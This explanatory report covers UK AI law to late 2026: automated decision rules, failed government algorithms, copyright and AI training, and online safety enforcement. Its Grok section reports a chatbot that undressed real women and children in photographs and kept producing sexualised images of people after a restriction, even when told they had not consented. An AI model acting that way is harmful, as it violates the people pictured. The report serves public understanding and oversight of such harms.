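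A nurse applies online for a £6,000 loan. The lender's software checks six months of her bank transactions and her credit file, which wrongly includes a default by someone with a similar name. It predicts that she will miss payments and refuses her within seconds, without anyone at the lender seeing the application.

Both the old and the new rules apply to the automatic refusal of online credit, because the ICO lists it as a significant decision in both versions of its guidance.

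| Question | Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D, from 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the software refuse her by itself? | Only if the contract required it, a law authorised it or she explicitly consented | Yes, on an ordinary legal ground such as legitimate interests |
| What must the lender explain? | Mainly how its automated decisions work and what they could mean for her | Also how it reached this particular decision |
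| Can she ask for a human? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the software use health data? | Only with explicit consent or for substantial public interest | Only with explicit consent to all the processing, or if a contract or law requires or authorises the decision and there is also a substantial public interest |
| What if an employee properly reviews the refusal first? | Article 22 does not apply | The new safeguards do not apply |

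Before the reform, the lender would probably have argued that it needed an automated decision to enter into the contract. The nurse could have replied that an employee could have read her application the next morning. The lender no longer has to show that the contract required an automated decision, but it still needs a legal ground for using her data. In *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026), the ICO says that speed and consistency are not enough on their own to make automation "necessary".

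The explanation is the most useful thing she gains. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a loan applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. If the lender mentions the default, she can show that it isn't hers. The lender must normally act on her challenge within a month, though it can take two more months if the case is complex. The refusal stands while she waits, and she may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

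The stricter rule would apply if the software had inferred from payments to a clinic that she was ill and lowered her score as a result. The lender would then need her explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and reducing bad loans would be unlikely to qualify as one.

Another difficulty is that someone other than the lender may make the real decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. British courts can consider that ruling but do not have to follow it.

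Recruiters probably gained more from the reform than lenders. The ICO thinks the contract ground does not fit the automatic shortlisting of job applicants, because the employer will never have a contract with most of them. It also considers consent doubtful, because the employer has so much more power than the applicant. On that reasoning, Article 22 seldom allowed employers to let software reject applicants by itself. Employers can now rely on legitimate interests instead.

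The industry body techUK supported the reform in its *Briefing on automated decision making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill*. It argued that most automated decisions were low-risk, citing faster logins, personalised services and initial credit checks. This is a weak argument for changing Article 22, which never covered decisions without a significant effect. The ICO considers that a credit check does have a significant effect if it ends in an automatic refusal.

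### Guidance, enforcement and the EU's approval

Companies have had to follow the new rules since February with only draft guidance on what they mean. The ICO planned to publish the final guidance in winter 2026, according to its list of *Technology* guidance. It will also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising, still described both as forthcoming when it was published on 13 November.

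The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, with the same powers but a board instead of a single commissioner (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

The nurse's rights offer much less protection if nobody enforces them. From mid-2021 to late 2025, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), handled about 40,000 complaints a year but issued only 12 fines and 12 enforcement notices in total, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025). Many complaints are minor or unfounded, and some companies put things right without a formal order, so the ratio exaggerates the problem. But in June 2026 critics threatened legal action over thousands of complaints they said the ICO had ignored, Computer Weekly reported in *UK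 data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

The European Commission had to decide whether British data protection was still "essentially equivalent" to the EU's after the reform. If it wasn't, companies would need extra legal arrangements to send personal data from the EU to Britain. The Commission approved the British rules on 19 December 2025, about seven weeks before the new articles took full effect. The approval, known as an adequacy decision, runs until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years, according to a Commission press release.

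The Commission gave two reasons for accepting the new rules on automated decisions. First, people could still get a human to intervene in every significant case. Second, when data was collected in the EU, a company there would usually make any automated decision about it, under EU law. The second reason is sensible for people in the EU, but it has no bearing on how well the rules protect people in the UK.

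The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators, had been more worried about future changes. It noted that ministers could now alter parts of the framework, including the rules on automated decisions, with less parliamentary scrutiny, and it asked the Commission to identify the areas it would watch (EDPB, 2025). Ministers have a fairly strong reason not to use Article 22D to weaken the test of human involvement, because doing so could put the EU's approval at risk.

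### What the unions wanted

Unions wanted stronger rules for automated decisions at work. On 18 April 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation that represents most British unions, published a draft Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. Lawyers wrote it with advice from a committee that included techUK and the professional body for human resources managers.

The TUC bill would have covered "high-risk" decisions about workers and job applicants, such as hiring, discipline and dismissal, even when AI only helped a manager decide. This is its most important difference from the data protection rules, whose safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. Under the ICO's guidance, the safeguards apply when software sets a factory worker's pay for each shift. They do not apply when a clocking-in system flags an employee as late and a manager reviews the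 data before issuing a warning. Much AI at work is closer to the second example, in which a manager makes the decision.

Employers would have had to assess the risks of a system before using it for such decisions, consult workers or their unions about it, and keep a register of the AI they used. Workers could have demanded a personal explanation of a decision and required a human to reconsider it. A dismissal that relied unfairly on AI would have been automatically unfair, and an employer accused of discrimination would have had to prove that its system did not discriminate. The TUC also wanted a ban on harmful uses of emotion recognition, a right for unions to receive the data employers collect on their members, and a right to disconnect from work.

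Employers generally object to such rules because equality, data protection and unfair dismissal law already apply to decisions made with AI. They also worry that a broad definition of high risk would cover ordinary scheduling software, and that consultation would delay useful changes. The cost is a real concern for a small business that buys a standard product without knowing how it works. But such a business is also the least likely to notice that the product is biased, and existing laws mostly help workers after they have lost pay or their jobs.

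Unions have obtained little of this in law. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised in its plan for workers' rights to make employers consult and negotiate with staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 contains no such duty. Ministers also dropped the right to disconnect, which Labour had promised in a weaker form. The Act gives unions better access to workplaces and makes it easier for them to win recognition. This should help them bargain over AI where they have members, though most private-sector workers do not belong to a union.

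### Four government systems that went wrong

The state makes more consequential decisions about people than almost any employer, and those people usually have no alternative to it. Four of its automated systems have drawn serious criticism since 2017.

**Exam grades.** When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had to award A-level grades without exams. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's model then calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from its results in previous years and its current students' earlier exam results, and assigned them in rank order. An outstanding student at a school that had rarely produced top grades could be denied one because of earlier students' results.

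The model lowered about 39% of teachers' predicted grades. It relied on teachers' predictions for very small classes, where past results were a poor guide. Private schools had more of these classes. The share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the case as an example of secrecy making a controversy worse.

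Students protested, and some threatened to sue. Ofqual and ministers abandoned the model on 17 August, four days after publishing the results, without an order from a court or regulator. They let students keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Ofqual denied that Article 22 applied, arguing that teachers and exam board staff had been involved. But no teacher could change a grade once the model had calculated it.

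**Visa applications.** From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications into red, amber and green. The department kept a secret list of nationalities it considered risky, and applicants from those countries were more likely to get a red rating. Officials examined red applications more sceptically and refused more of them. Those refusals could then help keep the nationality on the list and make the tool's predictions appear correct.

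Officials still took the final decision, which made Article 22 hard to use. But at one office the borders inspector examined in 2017, officials approved about 96% of green applications and only about half of red ones. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between applicants. The inspector warned that the tool could become the decision-maker in practice.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool in court as race discrimination under the Equality Act. In August 2020, before the hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using it and promised a redesign. It did not admit breaking the law, so the case set no precedent.

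**Police facial recognition.** South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras in public places scanned passers-by, and software compared their faces with a watchlist, typically of 400 to 800 people. If the software found a possible match, an officer decided whether to stop the person. It almost immediately deleted the data of people who did not match. At the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017, 2,297 of the system's 2,470 alerts (about 93%) were wrong.

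Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face the police had probably scanned twice, challenged the force with the help of the campaign group Liberty. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three points in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, which breached the right to private life. The force's data protection assessment was inadequate. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as the public sector equality duty required, though the court did not find that the software was biased.

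The judgment did not ban the technology, and South Wales Police resumed using it in 2022 after changing its policies. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the software and found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups at the setting the police used. At more sensitive settings, the software wrongly matched black people more often. The case led to this test, which the force should have commissioned before it first used the cameras.

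**Benefit fraud.** The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for universal credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. The model learns from past cases and flags requests for staff to check. In February 2024 the department compared the model's results across groups and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The findings became public that December, when The Guardian reported on documents that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The department had not tested for bias by race or sex.

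A separate DWP model picked out housing benefit claims for councils to review. Figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch showed that about two-thirds of the claims it flagged were legitimate, and that officials had reviewed more than 200,000 people's claims unnecessarily over three years. People on low incomes had to prove their entitlement again. The department had expected a higher success rate based on its pilot, though a fraud check that is right a third of the time may still be far better than picking claims at random.

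No court or regulator appears to have stopped either DWP model. The department said the disparities in the advances model raised no immediate concern about discrimination, because staff always made the final decision. That reasoning is plausible for the final decision, but a person the model flags may still wait longer for money they need for food.

### Whether the law acted in time

Article 22 did not stop any of the four. Each organisation could point to people somewhere in the process, a defence that the new definition may make harder. A visa officer who nearly always followed a red rating might not count as meaningfully involved under the ICO's test. The police have their own version of the new rules. They can withhold information about an automated decision to protect an investigation, provided that a human reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

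Equality and human rights law worked better, but only after the tools had been in use for years. The Home Office ran its visa tool for about five years before withdrawing it, and South Wales Police had used facial recognition for three years when Bridges won his case. Both cases also needed a campaign group with lawyers. The exam grades were corrected fastest, mainly for political reasons.

The law requires public bodies to consider equality before they act and to assess high-risk uses of personal data before they begin. These checks should have caught the problems earlier, but each body normally judges its own work. Ofqual, for example, carried out an equality analysis and concluded that its model introduced no bias. The Commons Education Committee raised concerns about the grading model a month before results day, and the borders inspector criticised the visa tool three years before its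 withdrawal, but neither had the power to order a stop.

These cases are all known failures, so they probably make the law look worse than it is. If a department dropped a biased tool after a proper assessment, the public would usually not hear about it.

### The transparency standard

The government's main attempt to expose such problems sooner is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template first published in November 2021. Public bodies use it to record what a tool does, why they need it, what data it uses, how humans oversee it and what the risks are. The government publishes these records in a database on its website.

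Ministers announced in February 2024 that departments would have to use the standard. That November, The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had published a record since the announcement. The requirement now also applies to public bodies that provide services or deal directly with the public, for tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with people. The requirement is government policy, so a department that ignores it does not break the law.

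The official counts are not entirely consistent. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark (2025) told Parliament, in an answer titled *Public Sector*, that public bodies had published over 70 records. In November Ian Murray (2025) said "over 36", probably an old figure, in another answer with the same title. By April 2026 the total had reached 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

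The same article reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March that year. That would be full compliance only with a list the departments had drawn up themselves, which left out tools identified later and those of their associated public bodies. Nobody has published a reliable total of the tools in use, so people outside government can't calculate what share the 125 records represent. When an MP asked in early 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, pointed to the transparency records.

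The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) described plans to bring more public bodies under the standard and check whether its records were achieving their purpose. The team responsible for the standard evaluated the records' effect on public understanding and trust in March 2026, according to its progress page, *Working in the open*.

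The standard would now cover Ofqual, the Home Office and the DWP, but it is not mandatory for local police forces or councils. With a record of the visa tool, campaigners might have learned years earlier that nationality affected the ratings. The Home Office might still have left out the list of countries, because departments can withhold sensitive details. The DWP has a better reason for secrecy, since fraudsters could learn from a full description of its models, but it could publish error rates and bias test results without helping them.

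## Copyright and AI training

Private AI developers have no equivalent of the transparency standard for public bodies. No British law requires them to disclose which books, songs or photographs they used to train a model, even where copyright law required them to get the owners' permission. Writers, musicians and publishers have campaigned for a disclosure requirement since late 2024, when ministers proposed to let developers use more copyrighted work without permission.

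### What the law says about copying

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a substantial part of a protected work in Britain needs a licence from the owner unless an exception applies. Copyright does not cover facts or ideas, so a person can study novels to learn how plots work, but a computer has to copy the novels first. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a developer may copy works when it downloads a dataset, when it cleans and converts the files, and during training. Any of these copies can infringe copyright, even if the finished model contains none of the works.

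Two exceptions might help a developer, but both are narrow. Since 2014, section 29A has let people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer for non-commercial research. A university team can use it to look for patterns in journals that its library subscribes to, but a company can't use it to train a commercial chatbot. Section 28A allows temporary copies, such as those a browser makes to display a web page, but only if they are an essential part of a technical process and have no economic significance of their own. A stored collection of training data is unlikely to meet these conditions.

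Developers can largely avoid these limits by training abroad, because copyright is territorial and the law that applies is that of the country where the copying happens. The large AI companies told the government that they train their foundation models outside Britain, usually in the United States. British authors whose work is copied there have to rely on American law, under which the companies defend the copying as "fair use", a flexible defence whose application to AI is the subject of dozens of lawsuits. The EU allows commercial data mining unless the copyright owner has opted out, and Japan and Singapore have their own exceptions.

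British companies can also train abroad, but this is harder for small ones. Many British start-ups train existing models further on specialist datasets, often in Britain, and may lack the money or legal advice to do it elsewhere. In practice, Britain's strict copyright law limits them more than it limits OpenAI.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence that the model was trained in Britain. It dropped its main claim about training, which also ended a related claim about its database, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. After Stability blocked the prompts in question, Getty also dropped a claim about the images Stable Diffusion produced, according to SCL's *High Court issues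 eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

The main copyright claim left was secondary infringement. A person can infringe copyright by importing or dealing in an "article" made abroad if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. The law counts an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this covered Stable Diffusion, because Stability had copied Getty's photographs to make it. Stability replied that an article had to be a physical object and that something containing no copy could not be an infringing copy (Wiggin, 2025).

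In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty on nearly every step. She held that an article could be intangible and that making the model available for download in Britain amounted to importing it. She also found that, if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have had reason to know it, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermarks appeared, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. But the claim failed because the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, did not store any of the photographs. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over early versions that reproduced its watermarks.

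The ruling may not protect every model. Models can memorise works that appear often in their training data, and a Munich court has held that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics, because it could output them. A British claimant with similar evidence might win under Smith's reasoning. She also did not decide whether training in Britain would have infringed copyright, and she had this recorded in the court order, as Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* notes.

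In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt, 2025). If Getty wins, companies could be liable in Britain for offering a model trained abroad on unlicensed work, even if the model stores none of that work. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

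### Four options and 11,520 responses

The government opened a consultation on changing the law on 17 December 2024, before the Getty trial, and closed it on 25 February 2025. It offered four options and said it preferred the last:

| Option | Effect on AI training | Respondents who preferred it | Examples of supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 10% | Some creative, academic and technology bodies |
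| 1 | A licence in every case, with stronger transparency | 81% | Publishers, UK Music, the Motion Picture Association |
| 2 | Free use of lawfully accessed works for data mining, with no opt-out | The fewest | OpenAI, Anthropic, the Startup Coalition |
| 3 | The same, unless the owner opts out, with transparency rules | 3% | The IP Federation; Google, with changes |

Most of the 11,520 responses came from creators and their industries, many people sent template letters written by campaigners, and officials counted each letter separately, so these figures do not measure public opinion. But the result was still a failure for ministers, because they had designed option 3 as a compromise and many AI developers did not want it either.

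### The case for licences

Creators object to option 3 on principle. UK Music said consent "must be obtained, never assumed". Creators also fear that a company could use an illustrator's drawings without paying her and then sell a service that takes her customers. The British Copyright Council said options 2 and 3 would break the Berne Convention. That treaty allows exceptions only in special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner.

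Copyright owners' best practical argument against an exception is that AI companies already buy licences. Getty sells rights for AI training and shares the fees among the owners of the images. Reddit has deals that let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts. The Independent Publishers' Guild said 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active talks. The Publishers' Association cited an estimate that developers spend only 0.1% of their budgets on licences, so it thought the market could grow a great deal if owners could enforce their rights. An exception would leave owners trying to sell licences for work that developers could use for free.

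Individual creators benefit much less from the existing market. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that few deals had benefited them and that any payments would be very small. Independent record labels said very few smaller AI developers had approached them. Compulsory licensing might therefore mainly enrich large publishers and image libraries, although a copyright exception would leave individual creators unpaid.

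### The developers' case

Developers argue that a model learns patterns from works to produce something new. Google described its models as networks of "learned relationships", not databases. Developers also argue that if copyright leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use, it should not matter that a machine has to make a copy to learn them. The BioIndustry Association made this point about medical research, where software may read thousands of papers to find a possible drug without competing with their authors.

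Large developers also say that strict copyright law sends investment abroad. OpenAI said American fair use gave it enough legal certainty to invest in the United States, and Anthropic thought option 2 would help developers improve safety, reduce bias and build more advanced models in Britain. The Startup Coalition argued that the other options would widen the gap between start-ups and the "tech giants". It also said companies would train on British work abroad whatever Parliament did, so Britain would lose the economic benefit without protecting the work.

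This last argument is a strong one against relying on British law alone, but it also weakens the case for an exception. If companies can already train in the United States, a British exception gives them little reason to move, especially since electricity costs and the supply of computing power also affect where they train. The government reached a similar view in its report, and thought small British firms might use the exception more than large ones.

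### Why the opt-out pleased so few people

An illustrator who wants to opt out can add a file called robots.txt to her website, asking automated crawlers to stay away. The file does not cover copies of her drawings on a customer's blog or in a dataset that someone has already assembled. Some crawlers hide their identity or ignore the request. If she sells her work through other people's websites, she may not control those sites' robots.txt files. For a song, the composer, lyricist, performers and record company may each own rights and disagree about opting out.

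Copyright owners wanted an opt-out to apply to every copy of a work. AI developers wanted opt-outs to be signalled where and when they collected the work, because they can't easily remove it from a trained model. OpenAI warned that new opt-outs would otherwise create "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining".

Better software would not fully resolve this. If opting out were easy, the owners of the most valuable works would opt out, and developers would still need licences or would train elsewhere. If it were hard, option 3 would become option 2 in practice, and small creators would be the least able to protect themselves. Ministers could not say which would happen, so they could not show either side that it would gain from the compromise.

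### Baroness Kidron and the data bill

Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, turned the argument towards transparency. She used the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already going through Parliament, to press for a duty on developers to reveal what they had trained on. She argued that copyright owners can't enforce their rights or negotiate a price if they don't know who has copied their work. She told peers that blocking that information was "not neutral; it is aiding and abetting", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025).

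Ministers replied that the bill had never been about AI or copyright and would not change copyright law. They wanted to finish the consultation first. But the government had already named a preferred option, and Peter Kyle regretted that this had made it appear to take a side, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

After MPs removed the Lords' original copyright clauses, the two Houses sent new versions back and forth for about a month:

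| Date in 2025 | What the Lords did | What the Commons did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Backed regulations on disclosing training data; the government got only 125 votes | Rejected them, citing the Commons' control over public spending |
| 19 and 22 May | Backed a revised disclosure duty, 287–118 | Rejected it, with every opposition party that voted against the government |
| 2 and 3 June | Asked for a statement on infringement and a draft transparency bill, 242–116 | Rejected this, 317–185 |
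| 4 and 10 June | Insisted on the same request | Refused again, but offered a progress statement |
| 11 June | Accepted the offer | |

PYMNTS (2025) and PYMNTS's *UK Government Again Fails to Advance Data Bill in Parliament* (2025) report the Lords votes of 19 May and 2 June, and Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025) records the Commons vote of 3 June. The government's chief whip complained that by the last day peers had spent nearly 44 hours on the whole bill, including nine and a half on the previous four rounds of this dispute (Parallel Parliament, *Commons Amendments*, 2025).

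The bill had started in the Lords, and the law that lets the Commons override the Lords applies only to bills that start in the Commons. Continued deadlock between the two Houses could therefore have made the bill fail, but most peers were unwilling to let that happen to an elected government's bill.

Ministers had a reasonable argument against the early amendments. A training set can contain billions of items, many without reliable ownership information, so Parliament could have set a duty that small developers could not meet. The argument was weaker against the June version, which would have required only a draft bill and let ministers settle the details after the consultation. Over 90% of those who answered the consultation's question on disclosure wanted developers to reveal their sources. Technology companies also supported more transparency, though they wanted it to be voluntary and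 less detailed.

The Act required nothing of developers. Sections 135 and 136 required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI before 18 March 2026, and section 137 required the progress statement. Under pressure from the Lords, ministers had cut the deadline for the assessment and the report from 12 months to nine, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Parliamentary ping-pong on DUAB continues*. Kyle had also promised to deal with copyright in a later AI bill, which never appeared.

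### The 2026 reports and what followed

The government published the assessment and the report on 18 March 2026. The assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (UK Government, 2026), only illustrated the likely costs and benefits of each option. In the report, ministers said they did not know how much investment a change in the law would attract or how much it would harm the licensing market.

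The government abandoned the opt-out as its preferred option and decided not to pursue the broad exception for now. It also declined to apply British copyright law to models trained abroad but offered in Britain, because it feared that companies would withdraw models that British businesses depend on. On transparency, it promised to work with industry on best practice, which might inform a later law. Fairhurst (2026) wrote in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* that the government had "essentially binned all of its options".

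Ministers kept open one change to the law on training, saying they would gather evidence on a narrower exception for science, research or other public purposes, such as detecting harmful content online. The exception could exclude systems that compete with the works they are trained on, so a cancer researcher could use it but the developer of a music generator could not. This would address the BioIndustry Association's complaint with much less harm to artists, though it would not bring frontier training to Britain.

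Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose training data. In its reply of 27 August, the government referred to its review of best practice. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked who was now in charge of AI and copyright and when he would start a consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of people's faces and voices), which the government had planned for that summer. In early December 2026, developers still had no duty to disclose their training data, and the copyright exceptions had not changed since the first consultation opened.

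### Is it illegal to build a frontier model in Britain?

John Buyers, the CMS lawyer who thought Narayan had overstated the law, told Breese that in practice the minister's claim referred to the difficulty and cost of obtaining rights over such large datasets. Read that way, the claim is reasonable. A company that copied billions of unlicensed works in London to train a commercial model would probably infringe copyright, and the owners could seek compensation and a court order to stop it.

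But the law restricts only the copying of protected works, so a developer can train lawfully in Britain on its own material, on works whose copyright has expired, or on works it has licensed. Gregor Schmid, a partner at the law firm Taylor Wessing, said he knew of no leading case on training with copyright works, so Narayan was also more certain than the courts have been.

Copyright law does not stop people in Britain from developing frontier models. A company can employ its researchers in London, train the model in the United States and offer it in Britain. Under the Getty ruling, this is lawful if the model stores no copies of the works it was trained on. Section 29A also allows some training in Britain without a licence, however powerful the model, provided the research is non-commercial.

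## Online safety law, chatbots and synthetic sexual images

When a stranger uses AI to undress a woman in a picture, she has to rely on criminal law, data protection law and the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly for social media and search engines. Copyright law seldom helps her, because copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. Ministers have had to extend the other protections since January 2026, when a scandal broke over sexual images people were making with Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X.

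### What the Online Safety Act requires

The Online Safety Act covers "user-to-user" services, where people can see what other users post, as well as search engines and sites that publish pornography. In *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Woodhouse (2026) expects the Act to be in full effect by mid-2027.

A social network or search engine must assess the risk that people will use it to commit crimes or will see illegal content on it. It must then take proportionate steps to reduce that risk and give users an easy way to complain. For "priority offences", which include terrorism, child sexual abuse and intimate image abuse, it must also try to stop people from seeing the content. These duties took effect in March 2025. Since July 2025, pornography sites have had to check users' ages, and services that children are likely to use have had to protect them from some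 legal material, such as posts that promote eating disorders.

Ofcom publishes codes of practice and judges whether a company's systems are good enough, but it does not tell companies which posts to remove. In an investigation, it demands information, issues a provisional decision if it thinks the company broke the law, and considers the company's reply before making a final decision. It can then order changes and fine the company, with a limit of 10% of worldwide revenue for large companies. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

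Actual fines have been much smaller. By January 2026 Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, including one of £1 million against a pornography company. In September it fined another pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom, 2026).

### Which chatbots the Act covers

A chatbot falls under the Act if it has the features of one of the services Parliament had in mind, however safe or dangerous it is. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) sets out the tests, which give these results for common products:

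| Product | Does the Act cover it? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot on a social network whose answers other users can see, such as Grok on X | Yes, as part of a user-to-user service | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, remove it, protect children |
| An assistant that searches several websites to answer questions | Yes, as a search service | Similar duties for what users find through the search |
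| A companion app that can produce pornographic images, video or audio | Yes, under the pornography rules | Check users' ages |
| A one-to-one chatbot that does none of these things | No | None under this Act |

Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot produces. If the chatbot searches the web to answer a question, its answer is search content, but a picture it generates without searching is generally outside the Act unless the picture is pornographic or the user can share it with other users of the service.

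The pornography rules can also fail to address the main harm. Ofcom has fined a "nudification" site, which uses AI to make clothed people look naked, but the fine was for not checking users' ages properly. An adult who passed an age check could still have used the site to make a fake nude image of a colleague.

The gap matters more as more people use chatbots. About eight in ten British children now use them, compared with two-thirds of adults, and some in both groups use them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The clearest example of a product outside the Act is a companion chatbot that talks to one child at a time and offers no search or pornography.

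### Grok on X

In late 2025, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes a "deluge" of such images on X. The Grok account replied to requests publicly, so the people pictured and their followers could see the results.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The investigation was into whether X had tried to prevent illegal images, whether it had removed them quickly, and whether it had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. The duty to update the risk assessment is one of the few in British law that require a company to consider the dangers of a new AI feature before launching it, though the company does the assessment itself.

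X first restricted Grok's image tool on its network to paying subscribers. By 15 January, it said the Grok account could no longer be used to make intimate images of people. Reuters found that, at least at first, Grok still produced sexualised images on request after the change, even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

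Grok is also available as a separate app and website, run by Musk's AI company, xAI. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there because of the way the Act treats chatbots. It could only consider whether xAI was checking ages properly. Ofcom could therefore investigate an illegal picture that Grok posted on X, but not the same picture made for one person in the app. This distinction makes some sense in a law about what people see online, though it does not help the person pictured.

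Data protection law does not have this gap, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether or not anyone else sees the edited version. The ICO opened its own investigation into X and xAI on the same day, to examine how they had developed and deployed Grok, whether they had used people's data lawfully and fairly, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful images.

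Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information and announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it said it had found that accounts that had not passed an age check could still open pornography on X in certain conditions. X fixed this when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then dropped the child protection part of the case without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

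Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in early December, almost 11 months after the investigation began. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision or a fine. It had warned that such cases take months, and a rushed decision would be easier for X to overturn. But X announced its main change to Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, which suggests that publicity and the threat of enforcement helped victims more than the formal process has so far.

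### New crimes of making images and tools

Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime, even if AI had made the image, but making one of an adult and keeping it was not. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such an image or to ask for one. The offence of asking is useful because a user could otherwise argue that the chatbot had created the image.

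Ministers brought the offence into force on 6 February 2026, more than seven months after the Act received Royal Assent. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* reports that critics had accused them of delay and that the Grok controversy prompted them to act. The offence therefore did not apply to images of adults that people made with Grok in December or January. The definition of an intimate image covers nudity, sexual acts and underwear, so some images from the scandal, such as AI pictures of women in ordinary bikinis, may fall outside it.

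The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, went after the tools and the people who help others to use them:

| What the Act makes illegal | Longest sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting, supplying or offering a nudification tool | 3 years | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a tool for generating child abuse images | 5 years | Not in force by July 2026 |
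| Possessing a guide to making child abuse images with AI | 3 years | Not in force by August 2026 |
| Running or moderating an online service in order to facilitate child sexual abuse | 10 years | Not in force by August 2026 |

A nudification tool can be a program, a file or an online service. Prosecutors have to prove that a reasonable person would think it was supplied for making intimate images, but not that the supplier wanted people to misuse it. The supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent such images of people who had not consented. A general image generator with effective safeguards should therefore be safe from prosecution. A company that knew its generator was being used to undress people and did nothing would be in a weaker position, though a court would still have to decide whether it had supplied the tool for that use. Directors who agree to the offence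 or knowingly ignore it can also be convicted.

The offence on child abuse image generators targets people who further train an ordinary model on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Making or possessing the images was already illegal, but making or possessing the altered model was not. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet on abuse material says the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse.

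The Act also gives social networks and search engines 48 hours to remove an intimate image after someone reports it. A company that disobeys an Ofcom order to comply commits a crime (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime*, 2026). In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

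### Testing models without breaking the law

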